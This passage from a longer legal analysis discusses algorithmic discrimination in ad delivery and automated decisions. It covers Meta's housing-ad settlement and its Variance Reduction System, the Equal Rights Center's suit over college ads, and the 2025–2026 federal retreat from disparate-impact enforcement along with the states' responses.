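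Brody called the ruling "a watershed decision for online discrimination." It mattered for disparate treatment because it meant that a platform could be liable for supplying the tools. It did much less for disparate impact, because the Unruh Act generally requires intent, and the court found that Liapes had adequately alleged that Facebook knew insurers were deliberately targeting by age and gender. The court sent the case back without deciding whether her allegations were true.

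### The Justice Department's settlement

The federal housing charge became a lawsuit in June 2022, when the Justice Department sued Meta and settled on the same day. The Equal Rights Center's *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) describes the government's own test, which placed 150 housing ads aimed at people living near two towns, one 60 percent Black and the other 90 percent white. The users were similar in income, sex, age and location, but Meta disproportionately showed white users the ads for homes in the mostly white town and Black users the ads for homes in the mostly Black town.

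Meta denied wrongdoing, as Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022) reported. The company paid $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, the first court-supervised correction to Meta's ad delivery.

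For each ad, the system compares a group's share of that ad's impressions, or the times it was shown, with the group's share of all ad impressions the eligible audience received from any advertiser in the past 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences across groups. If men account for 50 percent of the eligible audience's impressions but 40 percent of the ad's, the variance is 10 percent. As the variance grows, the system raises or lowers Meta's bids for particular users to bring the two shares closer together. Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

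In a joint letter with Meta, the Justice Department (2023) told the court what share of housing ads had to come within each limit. These are the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, at the first and last deadlines:

| Variance limit | By April 30, 2023 | By December 31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 percent or less | 82.6% of ads | 91.7% of ads |
| Sex, 5 percent or less | 73.2% | 84.5% |
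| Estimated race, 10 percent or less | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5 percent or less | 54.3% | 61.0% |

The 10 percent limit is looser than it sounds. If an audience is split evenly between two groups, an ad shown 60–40 meets the limit, even though the second group sees it only two-thirds as often as the first. That ratio, 0.67, would fail the four-fifths benchmark that federal agencies have used for hiring. A 55–45 split has a ratio of 0.82 and just passes, but for race, Meta had to keep only 61 percent of these ads within that narrower margin.

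Imana and Shen's 2025 audit found other weaknesses in the terms. They count impressions rather than people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality. They also give every ad the same weight. The terms let Meta miss the 10 percent race target on 19 percent of ads, and in a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all impressions. Meta could therefore comply while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though Imana and Shen have no evidence that it does. The outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, could not easily detect this, since Meta pays it and it checks the arithmetic on data that Meta supplies.

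The researchers also tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads for a day at $20 each, labeling one ad in each pair as housing to switch the correction on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10 percent without the correction. The correction brought it below 10 percent in every case and below 5 percent in 15. The ads needed little correction for sex, since the variance was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 pairs that measured it.

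These results probably make the system look somewhat better than it is. Outsiders cannot see the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average delivery of the corrected ads, and those ads will naturally be close to their own average. The results are still good evidence that the correction has some effect. But corrected ads reached about 10 percent fewer people and cost advertisers 12 percent more for each person reached. In some tests, both racial groups, or both sexes, saw less of the ad. Imana and colleagues report that splitting an ad's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, and cost less.

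Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems much weaker. The audience for one hair-product ad was 60 to 65 percent Black without correction, 43 to 44 percent when the ad was labeled as housing, and 55 to 60 percent when it was labeled as a job or credit ad. This was only one ad, run three times, but Meta has no court-approved targets to meet outside housing.

Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The settlement and the court's oversight were due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an extension, and without one the settlement no longer stops Meta from weakening or dropping the system.

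### *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*

The settlement never covered college ads. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired for-profit colleges with public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. They looked mainly for pairs whose students differed in racial makeup. One pair was Strayer University, a for-profit whose students are 79 percent Black, and Colorado State University, whose students are 7 percent Black.

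The researchers ran both ads in each pair at the same time, with the same budget, and targeted the same audience of North Carolina voters, half Black and half white. Competition from other advertisers and differences in who was online therefore affected both ads alike. With neutral pictures, the for-profit ad's audience had a higher percentage of Black viewers than the other ad's in all six runs, and the gap was statistically significant in five. In one run, 54 percent of the for-profit ad's viewers were Black, compared with 47 percent of the other ad's. When the researchers used the colleges' real ads, which often showed students' faces, all six gaps were significant and one reached 12 percentage points.

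The audit shows that Meta's system treats the two ads differently, but it can't show why. The auditors acknowledge that users may differ in how well they know a school's brand or in their ties to its alumni. If more Black users already know Strayer, a model based only on each person's own past behavior could produce some of the same skew.

The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights nonprofit in Washington, filed a lawsuit based on this audit in the D.C. Superior Court on February 11, 2025. Its lawyers came from a private firm, the Lawyers' Committee, and the committee's separate Washington affiliate. Brody did not sign the complaint, but after leaving the Lawyers' Committee, he disclosed in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (2025) that he had led the legal team that investigated and developed the case.

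The suit alleges disparate treatment, disparate impact and deception. The treatment claim is that Meta chooses who sees college ads at least partly because of users' actual or perceived race, or proxies for it. To support this claim, the complaint lists data from which Meta could infer race, such as photos, friends and membership in groups like "Black Girls RUN! Washington, D.C." It also alleges that Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded what students clicked about their ethnicity. These allegations make it plausible that Meta's system can infer race, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the system uses race to choose who sees college ads.

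The impact claim does not require such proof. It rests on a clause in the District's Human Rights Act that forbids any practice with the "effect or consequence" of violating the act. The complaint treats the delivery algorithm as a neutral practice that steers ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users.

The deception claim is that Meta tells people it picks the ads most relevant to them as individuals, while partly using race to pick them. This claim seems to depend on the treatment claim, because Meta's statement is misleading in the way alleged only if Meta does use race. Brody cites a 1968 precedent in which the Federal Trade Commission found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising apartments without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants.

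Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court denied Meta's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2025. At this stage, a judge must assume the complaint's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* therefore does not find that Meta discriminated.

Meta first argued that the center had not identified a proper group of consumers to sue for. The judge held that Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District were a specific enough group, since local consumer law lets nonprofits sue on consumers' behalf. Meta also wanted the court to apply a narrower provision on ads that announce a refusal to serve someone, but the judge found that it did not fit because nobody had accused Meta of publishing such an announcement. The act's definition of a public accommodation now applies "whether or not" a business has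 a physical location in the District, which largely removes the obstacle that defeated Freedom Watch in 2020.

Third, Meta argued that the complaint showed neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified disparate impact. The judge answered that the complaint had identified a practice, a disparity and a causal link between them. This part of the order is thin. It does not address whether relevance could justify the disparity, and it describes the supposedly neutral practice as steering "based upon" race, which mixes disparate impact with intentional discrimination.

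Brody reads the order as upholding claims of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. That is a fair reading because the judge accepted the claim that Meta acted for a discriminatory reason, although the order never uses the term "disparate treatment." The summary at the top of Brody's article overstates the ruling by saying that the court held this was "archetypal" discrimination. The judge called it an "archetypal allegation," meaning that the complaint contained what such a claim needs.

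The judge followed a 2024 ruling on Section 230 by a colleague, Neal Kravitz, in a case about harm to children on Meta's platforms. Under that ruling, Section 230 protects a company only from claims over harm that comes from particular third-party content. The Equal Rights Center objects to Meta's choice of who sees the college ads, not to the ads' content, so the judge held that immunity did not apply.

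Four days later, a New York appeals court took a broader view of Section 230 in *Patterson v. Meta*, which arose from the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. It held that the law bars claims based on user-generated content that platforms make accessible through their algorithms, according to *A win for online speech in Patterson v. Meta* by Hogan Lovells, a law firm that filed a brief on the winning side. A court could reconcile the two decisions. The Buffalo plaintiffs blamed material that was harmful in itself, whereas a college ad is harmless whoever reads it, and the alleged injury comes entirely from the pattern of delivery. Meta's best reply is that deciding what to show to whom is what a publisher does. When Judge Williams ruled, neither the Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had settled the question.

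If the case goes further, Meta's main defense will probably be that it shows people relevant ads. Brody answers with *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which the Supreme Court held that a railroad could not justify denying a Black passenger a dining-car seat by showing that it served Black passengers well enough on average. But that railroad seated people by race under a written rule. The comparison works if Meta's model infers a person's interests from race, and is much weaker if the model relies on what each person has clicked on. In the second case, the plaintiffs would need to argue disparate impact. The Variance Reduction System, which Meta already built for housing ads, would be useful evidence for that claim because it may be a less discriminatory alternative.

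They will also need evidence from the District. The audit used voters in North Carolina, and Meta complained in its motion of "zero factual allegations" about how many Black users in the District had received such ads. The case was still pending when Brody wrote about it in November 2025.

### Advertising aimed at underrepresented groups

Advertisers also use targeting to reach people they have neglected. The 2024 draft of the American Privacy Rights Act would have exempted advertising aimed at "underrepresented populations" from its ban on discrimination. Brody told Congress that year that the exemption could permit "men only" financial advertising. His worry is reasonable, because a group can be underrepresented in one setting and dominant in most others. Men are a minority of American college students, for example, so a lender might describe a men-only ad for student loans as outreach.

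There is nevertheless a good case for some exemption. A Chicago union of construction-equipment operators ran Facebook ads that pictured its female members and were not targeted by gender, but about two-thirds of the people who saw them were men. The obvious remedy was to aim some ads at women, but Facebook's 2019 settlement ruled that out for job ads. A public university that wants more Black applicants faces a similar problem if Meta's system tends to show its ads to white users. The federal government has itself required such outreach. In 1972 the housing department began requiring developers in some of its programs to market homes to the groups least likely to apply.

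A narrower exemption could let an advertiser buy extra ads for an underrepresented group as long as its main campaign stayed open to everyone. That would allow the union to advertise to women and stop a lender from offering a loan only to men. However, regulators would have to look at whole campaigns and at who saw the main one, and advertisers do not fully control who sees their ads on Facebook.

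## The federal retreat from disparate impact and Brody's response

When the Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads in 2022, it alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Three years later, President Trump told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. His Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible."

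### What the order can and cannot do

Trump signed the order on April 23, 2025. It requires agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and to review pending cases within 45 days and existing consent judgments and injunctions within 90. It also requires the attorney general to start repealing regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by recipients of federal money, and to determine whether federal law preempts state disparate-impact laws.

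Trump also revoked the approvals that earlier presidents had given in 1966 and 1973 to parts of the Justice Department's Title VI regulations. Nearly everything else in the order depended on later agency action. A president cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, and instructions to federal agencies do not bind private plaintiffs, states or judges. The civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax concludes in its explainer, *Executive Order on Disparate Impact*, that the order had no immediate effect on disparate-impact law.

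The federal retreat probably weakens enforcement more for algorithms than for most practices. A federal investigator can demand a company's records before anyone sues, but a rejected applicant usually has to file a plausible complaint before getting those records, without seeing how the software treated anyone else.

### The racial-balancing objection

According to the order, disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, so businesses must balance their numbers by race to avoid lawsuits. This misdescribes the law, because a disparity alone does not establish liability and a company can usually keep a practice it can justify.

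The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made a more careful case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion issued on June 9. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had outscored others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The office infers that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to discriminate even when they have done nothing wrong. It argues that because the government may not discriminate by race itself, it may not pressure employers to do so.

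*Ricci* shows that the pressure is real, but also that Title VII already penalizes employers who give in to it too readily. The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. In *Inclusive Communities*, it upheld the doctrine for housing but warned of "serious constitutional questions" if statistics alone could establish liability.

The office wants courts to narrow the doctrine rather than strike it down. Under its reading of Title VII, an employer would be liable only when the facts strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It models this reading on *Louisiana v. Callais*, the 2026 case in which the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act the same way. A hiring practice would only need to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are related to the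 job.

Those are the two requirements that Duke Power imposed in *Griggs*, and under this presumption the company might well have won. The office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair account of the history, but the Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose and still ruled against it. The office also understates Congress's role when it says that Congress "acquiesced" in *Griggs*. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991, and one of its stated purposes was to codify "business necessity" as *Griggs* had used the term. *Callais* is still a strong precedent for the office, because Congress had also written a results test into the Voting Rights Act, and the Court narrowed it anyway.

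The office says in its opinion that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, so an employer who drops a feature from a model because it acts as a proxy for race may be breaking the law. Yet the office also says that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity can support an inference of discrimination. An employer offered such a model could therefore be accused of discrimination for adopting it because of the smaller disparity or for turning it down, so the office's reading would not remove the pressure it objects to.

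### What the agencies have done

In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its staff to close workers' pending complaints that relied on disparate impact. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, later requested the June 2026 opinion. In July the commission announced plans to rescind the hiring guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule and to stop collecting annual workforce data from employers, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The proposal to rescind the guidelines has since gone to the White House for review, Law360 reported, and does not appear to have taken effect. In October the commissioners voted to withdraw the EEOC's 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

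Workers can still sue under Title VII. They must first file a charge with the EEOC and get a right-to-sue notice, but the EEOC cannot block the suit. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* tells employers.

On September 16, 2025, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) told staff to put all their resources into cases with the strongest evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's notice *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*. On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation, arguing that courts should interpret the Fair Housing Act (HUD 2026). It does not appear to have issued a final rule.

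Tenants and buyers can sue without going through the department, and *Inclusive Communities* still lets them argue disparate impact. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) therefore advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. Without the regulation, however, plaintiffs would have to piece the standard together from court decisions. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts more complex litigation as a result.

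The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published the rule deleting its effects test on April 22, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact to supervise lenders or enforce the law, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Borrowers can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but they will have to persuade a judge that the act covers disparate impact. On June 12, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) that it does not, because the act's wording concerns the lender's state of mind, not the results. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they can disagree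 with both the bureau and the department.

The act also protects a creditor that follows a bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A court might therefore agree with a borrower's reading of the act and still award nothing for a loan denied while the new rule was in force.

On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, which apply to police departments, courts and others that receive its grants. The department did not take public comment first, and *When Machines Discriminate*, from the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil-rights groups, criticizes that omission. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs may sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. So if a police department uses software that produces an unintended racial disparity, residents cannot bring a disparate-impact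 claim under Title VI, and the Justice Department has given up its own.

On August 7, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact or "unfair discrimination" claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. The vote was 2–0. The FTC will still pursue lenders for intentional discrimination. It also agreed to modify some obligations in earlier settlements, including one with Passport Auto Group, the dealers it had accused in 2022 of charging Black and Latino customers more.

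Individuals have never been able to sue under the FTC Act. The change also complicates Brody's plans for legislation, because the model bill he recommended would require companies to send their full audit reports to the FTC. Congress could give the commission the authority it says it lacks, but could not easily make the commission use it. Enforcement would have to rely more on private suits, which Brody had already pressed Congress to strengthen.

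### The ban on enforcing state AI laws

Brody does not appear to have published a response to Executive Order 14281 itself, but a month after Trump signed it, he wrote about a threat to state law. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the "Big Beautiful Bill," a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on AI for ten years. *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* (Brody, 2025) argued that the ban would block nearly all state civil law wherever someone used a computer. Brody wrote it as a former director of the Digital Justice Initiative, not on behalf of the Lawyers' Committee.

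Brody based his argument on the ban's wording, which covered "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. He reasoned that this included laws that don't mention software, because applying a general law to a system regulates that system. He also thought the ban would apply to private lawsuits, since state courts are part of the state.

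The bill defined an automated decision system as a process that uses AI, statistical models or "data analytics" to issue a "simplified output" that replaces or materially influences human decisions. Brody said that "data analytics" describes almost everything computers do, that practically any output is simplified, and that an output is material if it contributes at all to a decision. He concluded that the term covered "any meaningful use of a computer." He had made much the same complaint about the 2024 privacy bill, though the effect there would have been to require audits of too many systems rather than to exempt them from state law.

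The House bill exempted state criminal laws. To qualify for an exemption, a civil law had to meet three conditions:

1. Its primary purpose and effect is to make it easier to deploy AI.
2. It imposes no substantive requirement on AI systems, unless federal law imposes the same one or a general law treats comparable systems without AI in the same way.
3. It imposes no fee or bond on AI systems, unless the charge is reasonable and applies equally to other systems.

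The drafters joined these conditions with "and," so Brody concluded that a law had to meet all of them to be exempt. A state civil-rights law that treats a hiring manager and a hiring model alike may meet the second condition, but it fails the first because its purpose is not to promote AI. Brody added that changing "and" to "or" would not help, since almost any law that charges no fee would then be exempt.

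The provision's sponsors maintained that it did not affect general laws. They had a good argument because the words about general laws would be nearly useless if the first condition excluded those laws anyway. Courts try to avoid such readings, and in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), a criminal sentencing case, the Supreme Court relied partly on that principle to decide what an "and" meant. A judge would probably have found a way to exempt general civil-rights laws, but would have had to fix the text to do it, and Brody was right that the obvious fix does not work. He expected at least five to ten years of litigation even if courts eventually narrowed the ban.

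His claim about computers in general is less convincing. The bill gave "a score, classification, or recommendation" as examples of a simplified output, and a court would probably not read that to cover every email or web page. This hardly matters for civil-rights law, because hiring screens, tenant scores and credit models fit even a narrow definition. The bill's exemptions determined whether states could still police these tools for discrimination.

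Brody found a further problem with the exemption for general laws. It required a comparable system without AI, and some software has none. Hiring and lending cases look fairly safe because people made those decisions long before computers did. But Meta's auction for each ad slot has no close human equivalent, and Brody named the Equal Rights Center's suit against Meta as one the ban could affect. Even on the sponsors' reading, states would have lost laws written specifically for algorithms, such as bias-audit requirements.

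The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the ban. By then senators had turned it into a condition on federal funding, so they were not voting on the House text that Brody had interpreted. Supporters tried to revive preemption through the annual defense bill later that year and failed again.

In his 2024 testimony to Congress, Brody was willing to accept some preemption in a federal privacy law, provided the federal standard matched the strongest state laws. The bill then before the subcommittee also preserved state civil-rights laws. The 2025 ban included no federal standard in exchange, so his opposition to it is consistent with that testimony.

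### The order of December 2025

After failing in Congress, Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that told agencies to argue that federal law already preempts state AI laws. Leah Frazier, who now runs the Lawyers' Committee's Digital Justice Initiative, criticized the order in *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* (2025). She explains that it directs the FTC to say when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs." The order singles out Colorado's AI Act, on the theory that a ban on algorithmic discrimination may force models to produce false results.

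Frazier first objects that many of these outputs are predictions, which are neither true nor false when a model makes them. Nobody can verify that a tenant is a high risk until the tenant defaults. This is true of a single tenant, but a model's predictions for thousands of tenants can be more or less accurate, and a badly written law could push a landlord toward a less accurate model. Disparate-impact law limits that danger because an alternative must serve the landlord's legitimate purpose.

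Her legal objections are stronger. Colorado's act, as it then stood, required reasonable care, disclosures and a chance to appeal to a human, but it did not require anyone to change an output. Frazier also points out that the FTC's ban on deception protects consumers from misleading claims, and a landlord who stops using a discriminatory screening tool has not misled anyone.

Neither an executive order nor an FTC policy statement can preempt state law without a basis in a federal statute. Title VII expressly preserves state employment discrimination laws, except those that require or permit something Title VII forbids. The administration could argue that this exception applies because state disparate-impact laws compel racial balancing. If the Supreme Court ever accepted the constitutional objection in full, state laws would also be at risk, since the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states.

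### The states' answer and Brody's

Fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Washington, replied on September 17, 2026, with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate-impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and say that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), and the attorneys general promise to keep enforcing the law in those areas.

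The guidance creates no new rights, but at least one of its signatories has used disparate impact against an algorithm since Trump's first order. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. She alleged that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by scoring them on the average loan default rate at their college. The protection people get from state enforcement depends on where they live, and most states did not sign the guidance.

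In February 2026 Brody called on Congress to pass the AI Civil Rights Act, which he said more than 80 organizations had endorsed. He also asked for limits on government surveillance and for the 2022 privacy bill, although he had criticized its private right of action as weak at the time. He described these bills as "important first steps."

Most of the article is about what advocates can do if major reforms remain out of reach. Brody compares AI to McDonald's, which sold low-quality food but made eating out affordable for ordinary families. He thinks a flawed tool is worth using when the stakes are low or the alternative is nothing. He suggests AI might help a public defender manage a huge caseload, or help advocates investigate civil-rights violations "when law enforcement will not."

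That second use could make up for some of the lost federal enforcement. Advocates could use AI to prepare fictitious job applications for tests of hiring software, or to search public records for disparities, at much lower cost than before. But unlike a federal investigator, they still could not make a company hand over its applicants' results.
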